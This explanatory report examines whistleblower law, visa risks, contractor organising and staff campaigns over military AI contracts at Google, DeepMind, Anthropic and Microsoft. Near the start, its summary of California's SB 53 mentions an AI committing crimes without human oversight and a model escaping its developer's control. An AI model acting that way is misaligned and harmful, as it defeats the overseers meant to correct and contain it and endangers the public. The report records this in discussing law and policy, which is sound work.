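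**SB 53** applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, an AI committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. This is close to one of the requests in the "right to warn" letter.

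The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so SB 53 is of little use to someone who objects to a Pentagon contract. The law also leaves out most employees. An engineer who keeps the computing clusters running can use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but may have no protection for reporting a grave danger that is still legal.

**New York's** RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents from January 2027, but it has no whistleblower section, so staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is in some ways better than California's AI law because it also protects people who refuse to take part in dangerous activity. Staff normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

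Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover dangers that no law yet forbids and stop employers from waiving its protection by contract. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

**The EU rules** give workers the most freedom to speak publicly. Workers may do so if they have reported a problem and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the directive does not cover staff in London because Britain has left the EU.

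Anthropic's staff gained another legal protection when the company sold shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders to managers, Congress or federal authorities. If Anthropic told investors that it had completed a safety test and a researcher knew it had not, the researcher could report a possible fraud without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

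None of the American laws above gives general protection to someone who takes a concern to a journalist or posts it online. Moral objections to lawful work are also largely unprotected, except where staff can raise them together as a dispute about their own duties.

### A letter, a post and a document

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco tests models for dangerous abilities and supervises nobody. The company plans to release a model three weeks early, even though tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

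Suppose a researcher and 80 colleagues write to managers asking for four more weeks of testing, an end to 70-hour weeks and a promise not to punish anyone who refuses to approve the release. The law very probably protects this letter, because they are acting together over their hours and duties. If the letter mentioned only the danger to the public, the company could rely on *Waters of Orchard Park* to argue that it was unprotected. A team leader who signed either version might have no protection.

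That evening the researcher writes online that staff asked for more time and shorter hours, and that managers refused. The post is probably protected too, since it describes a real dispute and reveals no secrets. A post that said only "This model is dangerous, don't buy it" would look much more like the leaflets in *Jefferson Standard*. The researcher would also lose protection by including the confidential test results.

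A researcher's legal protection for sharing a test report depends mainly on who receives it. SB 53 protects a researcher who sends it to the state attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger. Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who shares a secret in confidence with a lawyer or official solely to report a suspected breach of law. Neither law protects sending the report to a journalist, and the company could dismiss and sue a researcher who did so.

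Copying more than necessary is risky even if it is lawful to share the material with the first recipient. In January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, out of its network. It told Fortune (2021) that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them outside the company, and it dismissed Mitchell the next month. Before copying anything, the researcher would do better to ask a lawyer whether describing the report would be enough.

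If the researcher does all three things and gives the report to a journalist, the company will probably cite the leak as its reason for dismissal. The protected letter may then be little help, because the NLRB would ask whether the company would have dismissed anyone who leaked such a report, and the company could probably show that it would. The researcher's best evidence would be that the company kept on a colleague who had leaked something equally sensitive but had never signed a letter.

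## Immigrant staff, contractors and data workers

An organiser who asks different AI workers to sign the same letter may be asking them to take very different risks. If an AI company dismisses an American engineer over a protest, the engineer loses a salary and perhaps some unvested stock. A colleague on a work visa may also have to leave the country. If a contractor who rates answers from the company's model is dismissed, the company may deny that it ever employed them.

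### Visas that depend on a job

People from abroad do much of the leading AI research in the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, about 63% had taken their first degree abroad, including 38% in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and some of these researchers now have permanent residence or citizenship, so the share who need an employer's sponsorship to stay must be smaller. AI companies do not appear to publish that share.

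Most sponsored staff hold an H-1B visa, for skilled workers. Others have an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, or an L-1, for transfers within a company. All three groups may remain in the US for up to 60 days after their job ends, or until their permission to stay expires if that is sooner. They may not work under this rule during that period, and officials can shorten it (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). The law firm Seyfarth writes that officials have rarely done so.

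Dismissed workers can stay longer if they take certain steps within the 60 days, such as applying for a green card (permanent residence) or having a new employer file a petition for them, according to National Law Review. A well-known researcher might have an offer from a rival within days, but a junior engineer or a recruiter may need weeks of interviews. A new H-1B employer must then have the Labor Department certify the job's terms, which takes about another week.

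In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period. IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026) reports that workers would generally have to leave the country as soon as their job ended, unless they had another right to stay. DHS argued that the grace period separates workers' legal status from the job that justified it. The public could comment until 10 November, and there was no sign of a final rule by early December.

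The change would make dismissal much more dangerous than resignation, because someone who plans to resign can find a new sponsor first. Employers also dislike the proposal. Shen wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, which wants its members to be able to recruit skilled people already in the country. An AI company may therefore agree with staff who ask it to oppose the rule.

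| Status | Time to find another employer after dismissal |
|---|---|
| H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visa | Up to 60 days, or none under the proposed rule |
| Recent graduate on a student visa | 90 days of unemployment in total in the first year of work, or 150 over three years for science graduates |
| UK Skilled Worker visa | Usually 60 days from the Home Office's notice |
| UK Global Talent visa | No limit linked to a particular job |
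| Permanent resident or citizen | No limit |

The figures for graduates come from Brown Immigration Law's *Impact of Employment Termination on Nonimmigrant Status*.

Dismissal can also set back a **green-card application**. In the usual procedure, the Labor Department certifies that no suitable American worker is available, the employer files a petition, and the worker applies for the green card once a place is free. Because of annual limits for each country, Indian and Chinese applicants can wait many years. A worker who loses the job before the government approves the petition generally has to start again with a new employer. After approval, the worker normally keeps their place in the queue, but the new employer usually has to repeat the first two steps. Someone whose green-card application has been pending for 180 days can move to a similar job without starting again. Researchers with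 strong records can sometimes petition for themselves, so they don't need an employer to do it.

**Fees** have added to the uncertainty. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers outside the country. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 after 20 states sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on petitions that count towards the annual limit on H-1B visas. Trump renewed the original fee in September despite the court rulings.

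An H-1B worker who moves from one American AI company to another would normally avoid both charges. The proposed charge would apply to a recent graduate who needs a first H-1B visa, and the other might apply to a dismissed worker who had gone home, if the courts allowed it. Either charge would make a new employer more hesitant to hire someone known for protesting.

**Social-media checks** affect what visa holders are willing to say in public. Since December 2025 the State Department has reviewed the online activity of H-1B applicants and told them to make their profiles public. In a cable that month, the department also told officials to look for past work in content moderation or online safety, and to consider refusing applicants who had helped to censor Americans. The checks happen when someone applies for a visa, so a researcher already in the United States might face one only when renewing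 a visa abroad.

The government has also acted against people already in the country. In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper that criticised the university's response to the war in Gaza. Her case is relevant to immigrant AI staff who object to their employer's work for the Israeli military, though she was not protesting against an employer.

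### Equal rights and unequal exposure

American labour law protects employees whatever their immigration status. A researcher on an H-1B visa can sign a petition about working hours, join a union and vote in a union election on the same terms as a citizen. Under US immigration rules, H-1B workers also do not lose their status solely because they strike. That makes a strike safer for them than a mass resignation, after which they would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor.

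Remedies for violating those rights are less equal. In *Sure-Tan v. NLRB* (1984), the Supreme Court held that workers cannot collect back pay for any period when they had no legal right to be in the United States and work there. If a case takes three years, a citizen who wins may receive three years' pay, less other earnings, while a visa holder who had to leave after two months might receive almost nothing and would need a new visa to return to the job.

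Some forms of protest also carry extra risk for immigrants. Police arrested nine Google workers at the sit-ins of April 2024. Any citizen among them risked a criminal charge and the loss of their job, but a visa holder would also have risked their visa, because the State Department can revoke one after an arrest even without a conviction. Organisers who plan a sit-in should therefore tell participants when police are likely to make arrests, so that people can leave before then.

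The evidence that visa holders hold back from organising is consistent but thin. The most useful study is *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), for which Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 tech worker-organisers in the United States, from 28 workplaces, for about 90 minutes each. The study reports that H-1B workers had to be cautious about supporting a union publicly, for fear of retaliation and deportation. But the researchers found their interviewees through social media, a tech workers' group and a conference for organisers, so they mostly heard from people who had taken the risk of organising and could not measure how many visa holders stayed away.

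In October 2025 three unions, including the Communications Workers of America (CWA), sued the US government over its monitoring of visa holders' social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group which represents the unions, said that over 40% of non-citizen CWA members who answered a survey and knew of the monitoring had changed what they did online. Among all non-citizen members who answered, the figure was over 30%. Worried members were probably more likely to answer, and few respondents work on frontier AI. A better test for AI companies would compare the share of visa holders among a letter's named signers with their share of the company's staff, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

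Immigration enforcement can also lead people to join a union. KQED describes both enforcement and AI as new reasons for Silicon Valley's office workers to organise.

### Visas in London

Google DeepMind's London staff are in a similar position if they hold a Skilled Worker visa. Google has to tell the Home Office when it stops employing them, and the Home Office then usually shortens their visa to 60 days. To stay, they must find another licensed sponsor and apply again. Senior researchers may instead hold a Global Talent visa, which does not depend on one employer. No public figure exists for how many DeepMind staff hold either visa.

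British immigration rules treat lawful strikes reasonably well. A sponsor must normally stop sponsoring a worker who takes more than four weeks of unpaid leave in a year, but time spent on a lawful strike does not count towards that limit. It is uncertain whether a strike over weapons work would qualify as a trade dispute, and therefore whether it would be lawful. If a court decided that it did not qualify, strikers would lose protection from dismissal, and those on Skilled Worker visas could also lose the right to live in Britain.

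### Who employs a contractor

The outsourcing firm or staffing agency that legally employs a contractor pays and dismisses them, but the AI company decides how much work to buy, at what price and to what standard. A union that can bargain only with the outsourcing firm may therefore find that the firm can't afford a pay rise unless the AI company pays it more.

Under American law, two companies can be joint employers of the same worker, and each must then bargain over the conditions it controls. The National Labor Relations Board has changed its test for joint employment several times. A Texas judge blocked a broad version in March 2024, which left in place a 2020 rule that requires "substantial direct and immediate control" over matters such as pay, hiring or supervision. An AI company can often avoid being a joint employer under this rule by sending its instructions through the outsourcing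 firm's managers.

Google's contractors have tested these rules repeatedly. In spring 2023, a group of 58 people who worked on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas, voted unanimously to join the Alphabet Workers Union (Fortune, 2024). An outsourcing firm, Cognizant, formally employed them. At the end of February 2024, one of them, Jack Benedict, was telling the city council about their campaign when a colleague interrupted to say they had all just lost their jobs. Google said the contract had reached its agreed end date. The union accused both companies of retaliation (Fortune, 2024). It had made a similar complaint the year before, when most of the contractors on Google's help service lost their work during a union drive (Alba and Eidelson, 2023, *‘Incredibly suspicious’*).

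The legal results have been inconclusive. In January 2025 the NLRB ruled that Google was the joint employer of one group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision that April (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). Google can still contest the NLRB's April 2026 ruling that it should have bargained with a contractors' union. Even a union that wins its case may have no workers left to represent, because the client may have let the contract expire during the litigation.

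### The people who rate Google's AI

GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 people in the United States in May 2025 to rate and rewrite answers from Google's AI systems, including Gemini. An organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union told Fraizer that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", many of whom had master's degrees or doctorates, at first earned $28 to $32 an hour, but Outlook Business, citing WIRED, reports that GlobalLogic later brought in others through agencies at $18 to $22.

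On 21 January 2025 Ricardo Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the use of those channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but said that money and days off were not "really work-appropriate" subjects. US labour law generally requires an employer that allows talk about other non-work matters to allow talk about working conditions too.

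Levario complained to Hitachi the next day. The head of human resources replied at 8.59 the following Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock. Union membership then tripled. GlobalLogic also dismissed Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat that a team leader had gained access to. A third rater lost her job after warning colleagues that they might lose the right to join the union if they took on management duties. Her warning had some basis, because US labour law does not protect supervisors.

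Levario and Bailey complained to the NLRB, which then had too few members to decide cases. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet". Allwork.Space (2025) reports that in August 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products, most of them through firms such as GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Many blamed the cuts on their protests over pay and job insecurity. The timing supports their suspicion, but Google was also using fewer raters as its systems improved, and no public ruling appears to have settled why they lost their jobs.

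Raters know things that would be useful for governing these systems. Rachael Sawyer, one of the GlobalLogic workers, helped train Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful material, including images of child abuse. She told Fraizer that the company had asked her to sign a waiver acknowledging the work could harm her mental health. She refused, and her conditions stayed the same. A worker in her position may notice a failing filter before any researcher does, but she has far less protection if she reports it. California's SB 53, for example, would probably not cover her, because managing catastrophic risk is not part of a rater's job.

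### Data workers and moderators abroad

Data workers in poorer countries have even less protection. In 2021, workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI and took home less than $2 an hour. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm that also moderated Facebook posts for Meta. Daniel Motaung tried to organise a union among Sama's moderators in 2019, lost his job, and later sued Sama and Meta.

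Sama stopped doing content moderation in early 2023 and dismissed about 260 people. More than 180 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm that took over the work. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them for organising and that Majorel had refused to hire them. A psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to reports that lawyers filed in 2024.

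Kenyan courts have been more willing than American ones to look past the outsourcing firm to the company that hired it. In June 2023 a labour judge made the interim finding that Meta was the moderators' main employer and Sama only its agent. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta go ahead. The cases were still unresolved when Fraizer wrote in May 2025. By then the moderation work had moved to Ghana, where another group of moderators was preparing to sue. A court can order compensation for people who have lost their jobs, but it would find it much harder to stop a company from taking its next contract to another country.

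These workers have formed their own organisations. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to set up the African Content Moderators Union. In April 2025 moderators' unions from nine countries launched a global alliance, which had no American member at the time. The alliance can compare contracts across countries and embarrass a client that treats workers worse in one place than another, but it cannot force that client to bargain.

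AI also threatens these jobs directly. Sum and colleagues interviewed an American data analyst whose job had turned into labelling data for systems meant to automate it. Hundreds of the analyst's collaborators in India then lost their jobs because the company judged the AI had learned enough from them.

### Safeguards, and how they fail

**Anonymous signing** is the easiest protection, and about a quarter of the July 2026 signers used it. It works only if nobody leaks the list or signs on a work computer, which the employer may be monitoring. Anonymity can also weaken a later legal case, because a dismissed worker normally has to show that the employer knew about the protected activity, which is difficult if the worker hid it well.

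Supporters of the DeepMind union have gone further and tried to avoid visible leaders. Steinhorn reports that a "faceless" Serbian student movement partly inspired them. This approach makes it harder for managers to remove a leader, but somebody still has to recruit colleagues and meet the company. Interviewees in the 44-person study also described drawbacks to secrecy. One became more comfortable supporting the union only after seeing colleagues do so openly, and another felt that heavy security rules showed a lack of trust.

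A second safeguard is for **citizens and senior staff to speak out first**. They have more savings and no visa to lose, and a company would find it awkward to punish a junior immigrant for repeating what a famous scientist had already said. But senior staff who supervise others may have no protection under US labour law, so the people who can best afford to lose their jobs can be the easiest to dismiss. Those who speak first may also choose demands that suit themselves if everyone else keeps quiet.

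**Legal and hardship funds** can do a great deal for contractors at little cost to well-paid staff. Replacing the wages of 200 raters on $20 an hour for three months would cost about $2.1 million, or $2,100 each from a thousand engineers. For 200 workers on $2 an hour, it would cost a tenth as much. Money helps visa holders less after a dismissal than before one, because it cannot extend the 60-day grace period, so a fund would do better to pay immigration lawyers early to help people apply for green cards without their employer. Staff could also ask the company to keep dismissed visa holders on the payroll for a long notice period, since the 60 days usually start after the last day of paid employment. A fund may run out of money in a long dispute, and its donors may stop giving once their own demands are met.

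**Shared bargaining units** would stop a company from setting one group of workers against another. Since *Miller & Anderson* (2016), American agency workers and permanent staff have been able to form one unit without their employers' consent, but only if the client company is a joint employer of the agency workers. Google's contractors have struggled to meet that joint-employer test. British law is no easier for outsourced workers. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld a decision that outsourced staff at the University of London could seek recognition only from the contractor, not from the university where they worked.

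American bargaining units also exclude staff in other countries. An organiser of a losing union campaign told Sum and colleagues that failing to involve foreign staff had been a "huge error", because it let managers portray the union as hostile to them. Organisers can avoid this mistake by inviting foreign staff to meetings and consulting them on demands, even if they cannot vote in the election.

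The simplest safeguard may be **demands that cover contractors**, such as minimum pay for everyone who works on a model, or a rule that a new outsourcing firm must keep the existing workers. Google's employees won a similar measure in 2019. After more than 900 of them signed a letter supporting contractors who had lost their jobs, the company required its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. Google dropped the requirement in 2024 while fighting claims that it was a joint employer. Setting another firm's wages is evidence of control, so the law gave Google a reason to abandon a policy that had helped contractors.

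### Whether researchers speak for everyone else

The best-known campaigns by researchers have asked for very little on behalf of contractors. The reported demands of DeepMind's staff concern weapons, ethics and their own jobs, and the July letter concerned the pace of development. Neither obviously conflicts with contractors' interests, but a slowdown could harm them, because a company that paused training for three months would probably keep paying its researchers and stop buying work from raters.

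The pay gap also makes trust harder. One contractor in the 44-person study earned "literally a third" of what an employee across the desk earned for the same work. Another had taken a job at a famous company for $19 an hour and could not support a child on it. Sum and colleagues found that workers in less secure jobs tended to put pay and job security first, while others wanted more say in how the company was run. Their sample included only three people from subcontractors of large tech companies, so it is weak evidence of what contractors in general want.

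Some lower-paid workers also care about how AI is used. A data worker in the same study believed their labelling had helped train weapons and was furious that nobody had asked for their consent. That worker and a DeepMind researcher who refuses military work want much the same thing. But the researcher can refuse a project and probably keep the job, while the data worker may never learn what the project is.

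Researchers can reasonably claim to speak for contractors on a demand that contractors helped write and had a vote on. The Alphabet Workers Union comes closer to this than the open letters, because contractors can join it and hold office. Its engineers would take a legal risk by striking in support of the raters, because the raters work for a separate employer, GlobalLogic, and the strike could count as secondary action. The engineers could still refuse to take over the work of people dismissed for organising if they first made that refusal part of a dispute about their own duties.

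## Making a concession last and judging whether pressure worked

Google's minimum pay rule for contractors lasted about five years, and its promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven. Staff pressed for both, but management could withdraw either without asking them. The weapons promise has the longer record, which starts with a staff petition in 2018 and extends to a 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, on much broader terms than the contract staff first opposed.

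### Project Maven and the pledge

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Project Maven used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and that the results fed into military targeting. Most Google staff learned of the company's involvement in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, nearly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen resigned.

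Managers resisted at first, but on 1 June 2018 the head of Google Cloud told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google did not cancel the contract, so it could keep working under it for another nine months.

Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week after that announcement. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) describes them as a response to the outcry over Maven. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, so the pledge fell short of what the letter had asked for. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which the pledge did not prevent.

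Google deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Those words do not rule out any particular weapon. The *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* from Senator Markey's office called Google's explanation vague.

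Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reports that they described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This is a serious argument for supplying democratic armies, but a much weaker explanation of why Google also dropped its promise on surveillance, which had covered only surveillance that broke international norms.

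### The agreement of April 2026

By the spring of 2026 Google was already a large military supplier. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 contracts that could pay Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI up to $200 million each to build prototypes for uses including intelligence and "warfighting". Google's Gemini also powered the Pentagon's general AI platform. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform reached 1.5 million daily users within six months of its launch in December 2025.

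Staff who opposed classified work were therefore trying to stop the next step in an existing relationship. On 27 April more than 600 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google signed the agreement the same day, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, or the next day, according to The Next Web.

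The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for any lawful governmental purpose. It states that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States unless people keep adequate control, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. In a post on X quoted by Transformer, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's terms gave somewhat more protection, though OpenAI had published less of its contract.

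Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that staying engaged with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the company also played down how new the deal was, calling it an amendment to an existing contract.

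Many staff felt that managers had misled them. Alex Turner, a research scientist who campaigned against the deal for months and then resigned, writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). René Mayrhofer, a director, gave notice in June and complained that nobody was debating the deal inside the company (Business Today, *Management has lost its moral compass*, 2026). The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. Google said that month that it reviews public-sector contracts against its own policies and principles (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026), but the same management writes the principles, reviews the contracts and signs them.

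Google did keep some limits. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Next Web distinguishes here between building a particular weapon and selling access to a general model, but says the distinction probably means little on a classified network, where Google cannot monitor what the customer does.

### Why the promise did not hold

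Google's management could delete the AI Principles as easily as it had published them, because staff had no vote on the change and no legal claim afterwards. If staff had had either, the other pressures on Google would have led to a negotiation, or perhaps a lawsuit, instead of a change announced in a blog post.

Competition made Google's promise more expensive to keep. After Google left Maven, Palantir and other contractors picked up the work, so Google gave up the business without ending the programme. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, a year before Google changed its principles. Nolan reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. The sums had also grown. Reports in 2018 put Google's share of Maven at $9 million or more, while the Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy,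 according to The Next Web.

Staff had also lost leverage. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers, and that companies now thought AI might replace engineers. About 0.3% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees supported the April letter, a far smaller share than supported the 2018 petition. Fear of losing their jobs can explain only part of the drop in employee support. The 2018 petition had months to circulate, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of the new letter because the company said nothing about the deal.

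The government punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, which gave Google a reason to accept them. The Pentagon also showed that it could do without a reluctant supplier. By September it was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The threat of similar punishment may explain why Google accepted such broad terms in 2026, but it cannot explain why Google deleted its pledge, because it did so a year before the government acted against Anthropic.

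### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's use of spy tech* calls this the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft staff that takes its name from the company's cloud service, had demanded an end to all such work. The group told The Verge that the cutoff came less than a month after the group's sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

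The dates suggest that press reports mattered more than the protests at Microsoft's headquarters. In May 2025, after staff and the public raised concerns about earlier news stories, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the matter and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later, citing "additional and precise allegations". According to AP's *Microsoft reviewing Israeli military's use of its tech amid worker protests* (2025), the headquarters protests began the following week, so they cannot have caused that review.

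In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's data. He did not mention the protests, but that proves little, because crediting protesters would invite more protests. The contrast between the two reviews is better evidence. Microsoft could answer a general complaint by saying it had found nothing, but The Guardian had named a customer, a data centre and a use that Microsoft's terms of service forbade.

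People inside Microsoft probably contributed by talking to journalists. Ara's *Microsoft stores millions of Israeli spy data used to target Palestinians* reports that the investigation drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Earlier protests may also have made reporters and investors pay more attention. Microsoft also had a legal worry, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), because storing the data on servers in the Netherlands and Ireland might have exposed the company to European regulators.

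The decision was narrower than the group's demand, and Microsoft continued to sell other services to the ministry. According to BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the country within days of The Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that in August 2026 organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military.

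Even so, the cut-off has lasted, and it led to further changes. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the branch's work with the ministry. In June Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it promises stricter checks before national security contracts and describes a new channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. Staff who know of a breach now have an alternative to going to the press, though Microsoft still decides what to do about it.

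### Six questions for judging a campaign

Organisers tend to overstate their victories, and companies rarely admit to giving way. Anyone judging a campaign can guard against both by asking what staff demanded, what share of them took part, what changed, who could reverse the change, how long it lasted and what would have happened without the campaign.

The hardest part is judging how much a protest contributed to a result. Its effect is the chance of the result with the protest minus the chance without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after The Guardian's report Microsoft had a 70% chance of cutting off Unit 8200 without employee protests and an 80% chance with them. The protests then added ten percentage points, although the protesters got part of what they wanted. If Google had a 10% chance of leaving Maven without a staff revolt and a 70% chance with one, the revolt added sixty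 points. Writing down such guesses makes it harder to credit a campaign with everything that followed it.

Dates can rule out some explanations, as they do for Microsoft's August review. Comparisons with similar companies also help. Google and Amazon faced protests over their own Israeli cloud contract, Project Nimbus, but withdrew nothing, which suggests that protest alone was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because the Nimbus contract was different and no newspaper had published such precise evidence of a breach.

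| | Google and Maven, 2018 | Google and classified work, 2026 | Microsoft and Israel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | End the contract and never build warfare technology | Refuse classified military work | End all work for the Israeli military |
| Share of staff | Nearly 5% | About 0.3% | No reliable count |
| What changed | The contract lapsed and Google published a pledge | Nothing in the agreement | One unit lost some services, and Microsoft tightened its checks |
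| Who could reverse it | Management | Nothing to reverse | Management |
| How long it lasted | The pledge lasted six years and eight months | Not applicable | Still in place when the inquiry ended in June 2026 |
| Without staff pressure | Google would probably have renewed | Google would have signed | Microsoft would probably have acted on the press reports |

The Maven protest is the clearest success for staff, since managers had wanted to keep the contract and changed course as the revolt grew. A fair assessment is that staff kept Google out of openly weapons-related AI for most of a decade, while the Pentagon got the same work from other companies. That was a large gain for engineers who wanted no part in targeting, but a very small one for anyone who wanted the targeting programme to stop. The date of the assessment also matters, because an observer would have called the protest a complete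 victory in 2019 and might call it a failure in 2026.

### Ways to bind a company

Staff who win a promise can try to put it in a form that managers cannot change alone.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management | Usually nobody | Management can delete it at any time |
| Term in a customer contract | Company and customer together | Either of them | Staff have no say in it |
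| Collective agreement | Company and union together, until it expires | The union, if the agreement is legally binding | The employer may refuse to discuss products or customers |
| Board rule | Directors, and sometimes shareholders | Directors, and sometimes shareholders | The people it restrains may control the vote |
| Outside monitor | Whoever appoints the monitor | The monitor can usually only report | It depends on access to records |
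| Statute | Legislators | Regulators and courts | It takes years, and the government may be the customer |

A published policy is the easiest concession to win. Regulators may punish a company for deceiving consumers about a policy it still publishes, but the company can replace that policy with a new one. A simple way for staff to improve a policy is to ask for a notice period, such as 90 days between telling employees about a proposed change and making it. Google's staff would then have had three months to organise before the company dropped the pledge. Management could also scrap the notice period, but doing so would draw attention.

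A term in a customer contract has more force, provided the company wants to use it. Microsoft's standard terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, so it could cite a breach and disable the Israeli unit's services. Google signed away any such veto in April 2026. Staff who cannot stop a contract might therefore press for a right to suspend the service, which costs the company nothing when it signs. Somebody must also be able to detect a breach, and Microsoft has acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

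A collective agreement gives staff a legal claim of their own, at least in the United States. Even there, a ban on weapons work would be a weak term, because it is probably only a permissive subject, which an employer may bargain over but doesn't have to. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971) that an employer who changes such a term midway through a contract does not commit an unfair labour practice. The union could still sue for breach of contract. Once the agreement expired, the company could probably drop the ban without bargaining, whereas it would normally have to keep terms on pay and hours in place while talks continued. A personal right to refuse weapons work, if it counts as a working condition, would be safer both during the contract and after it expired.

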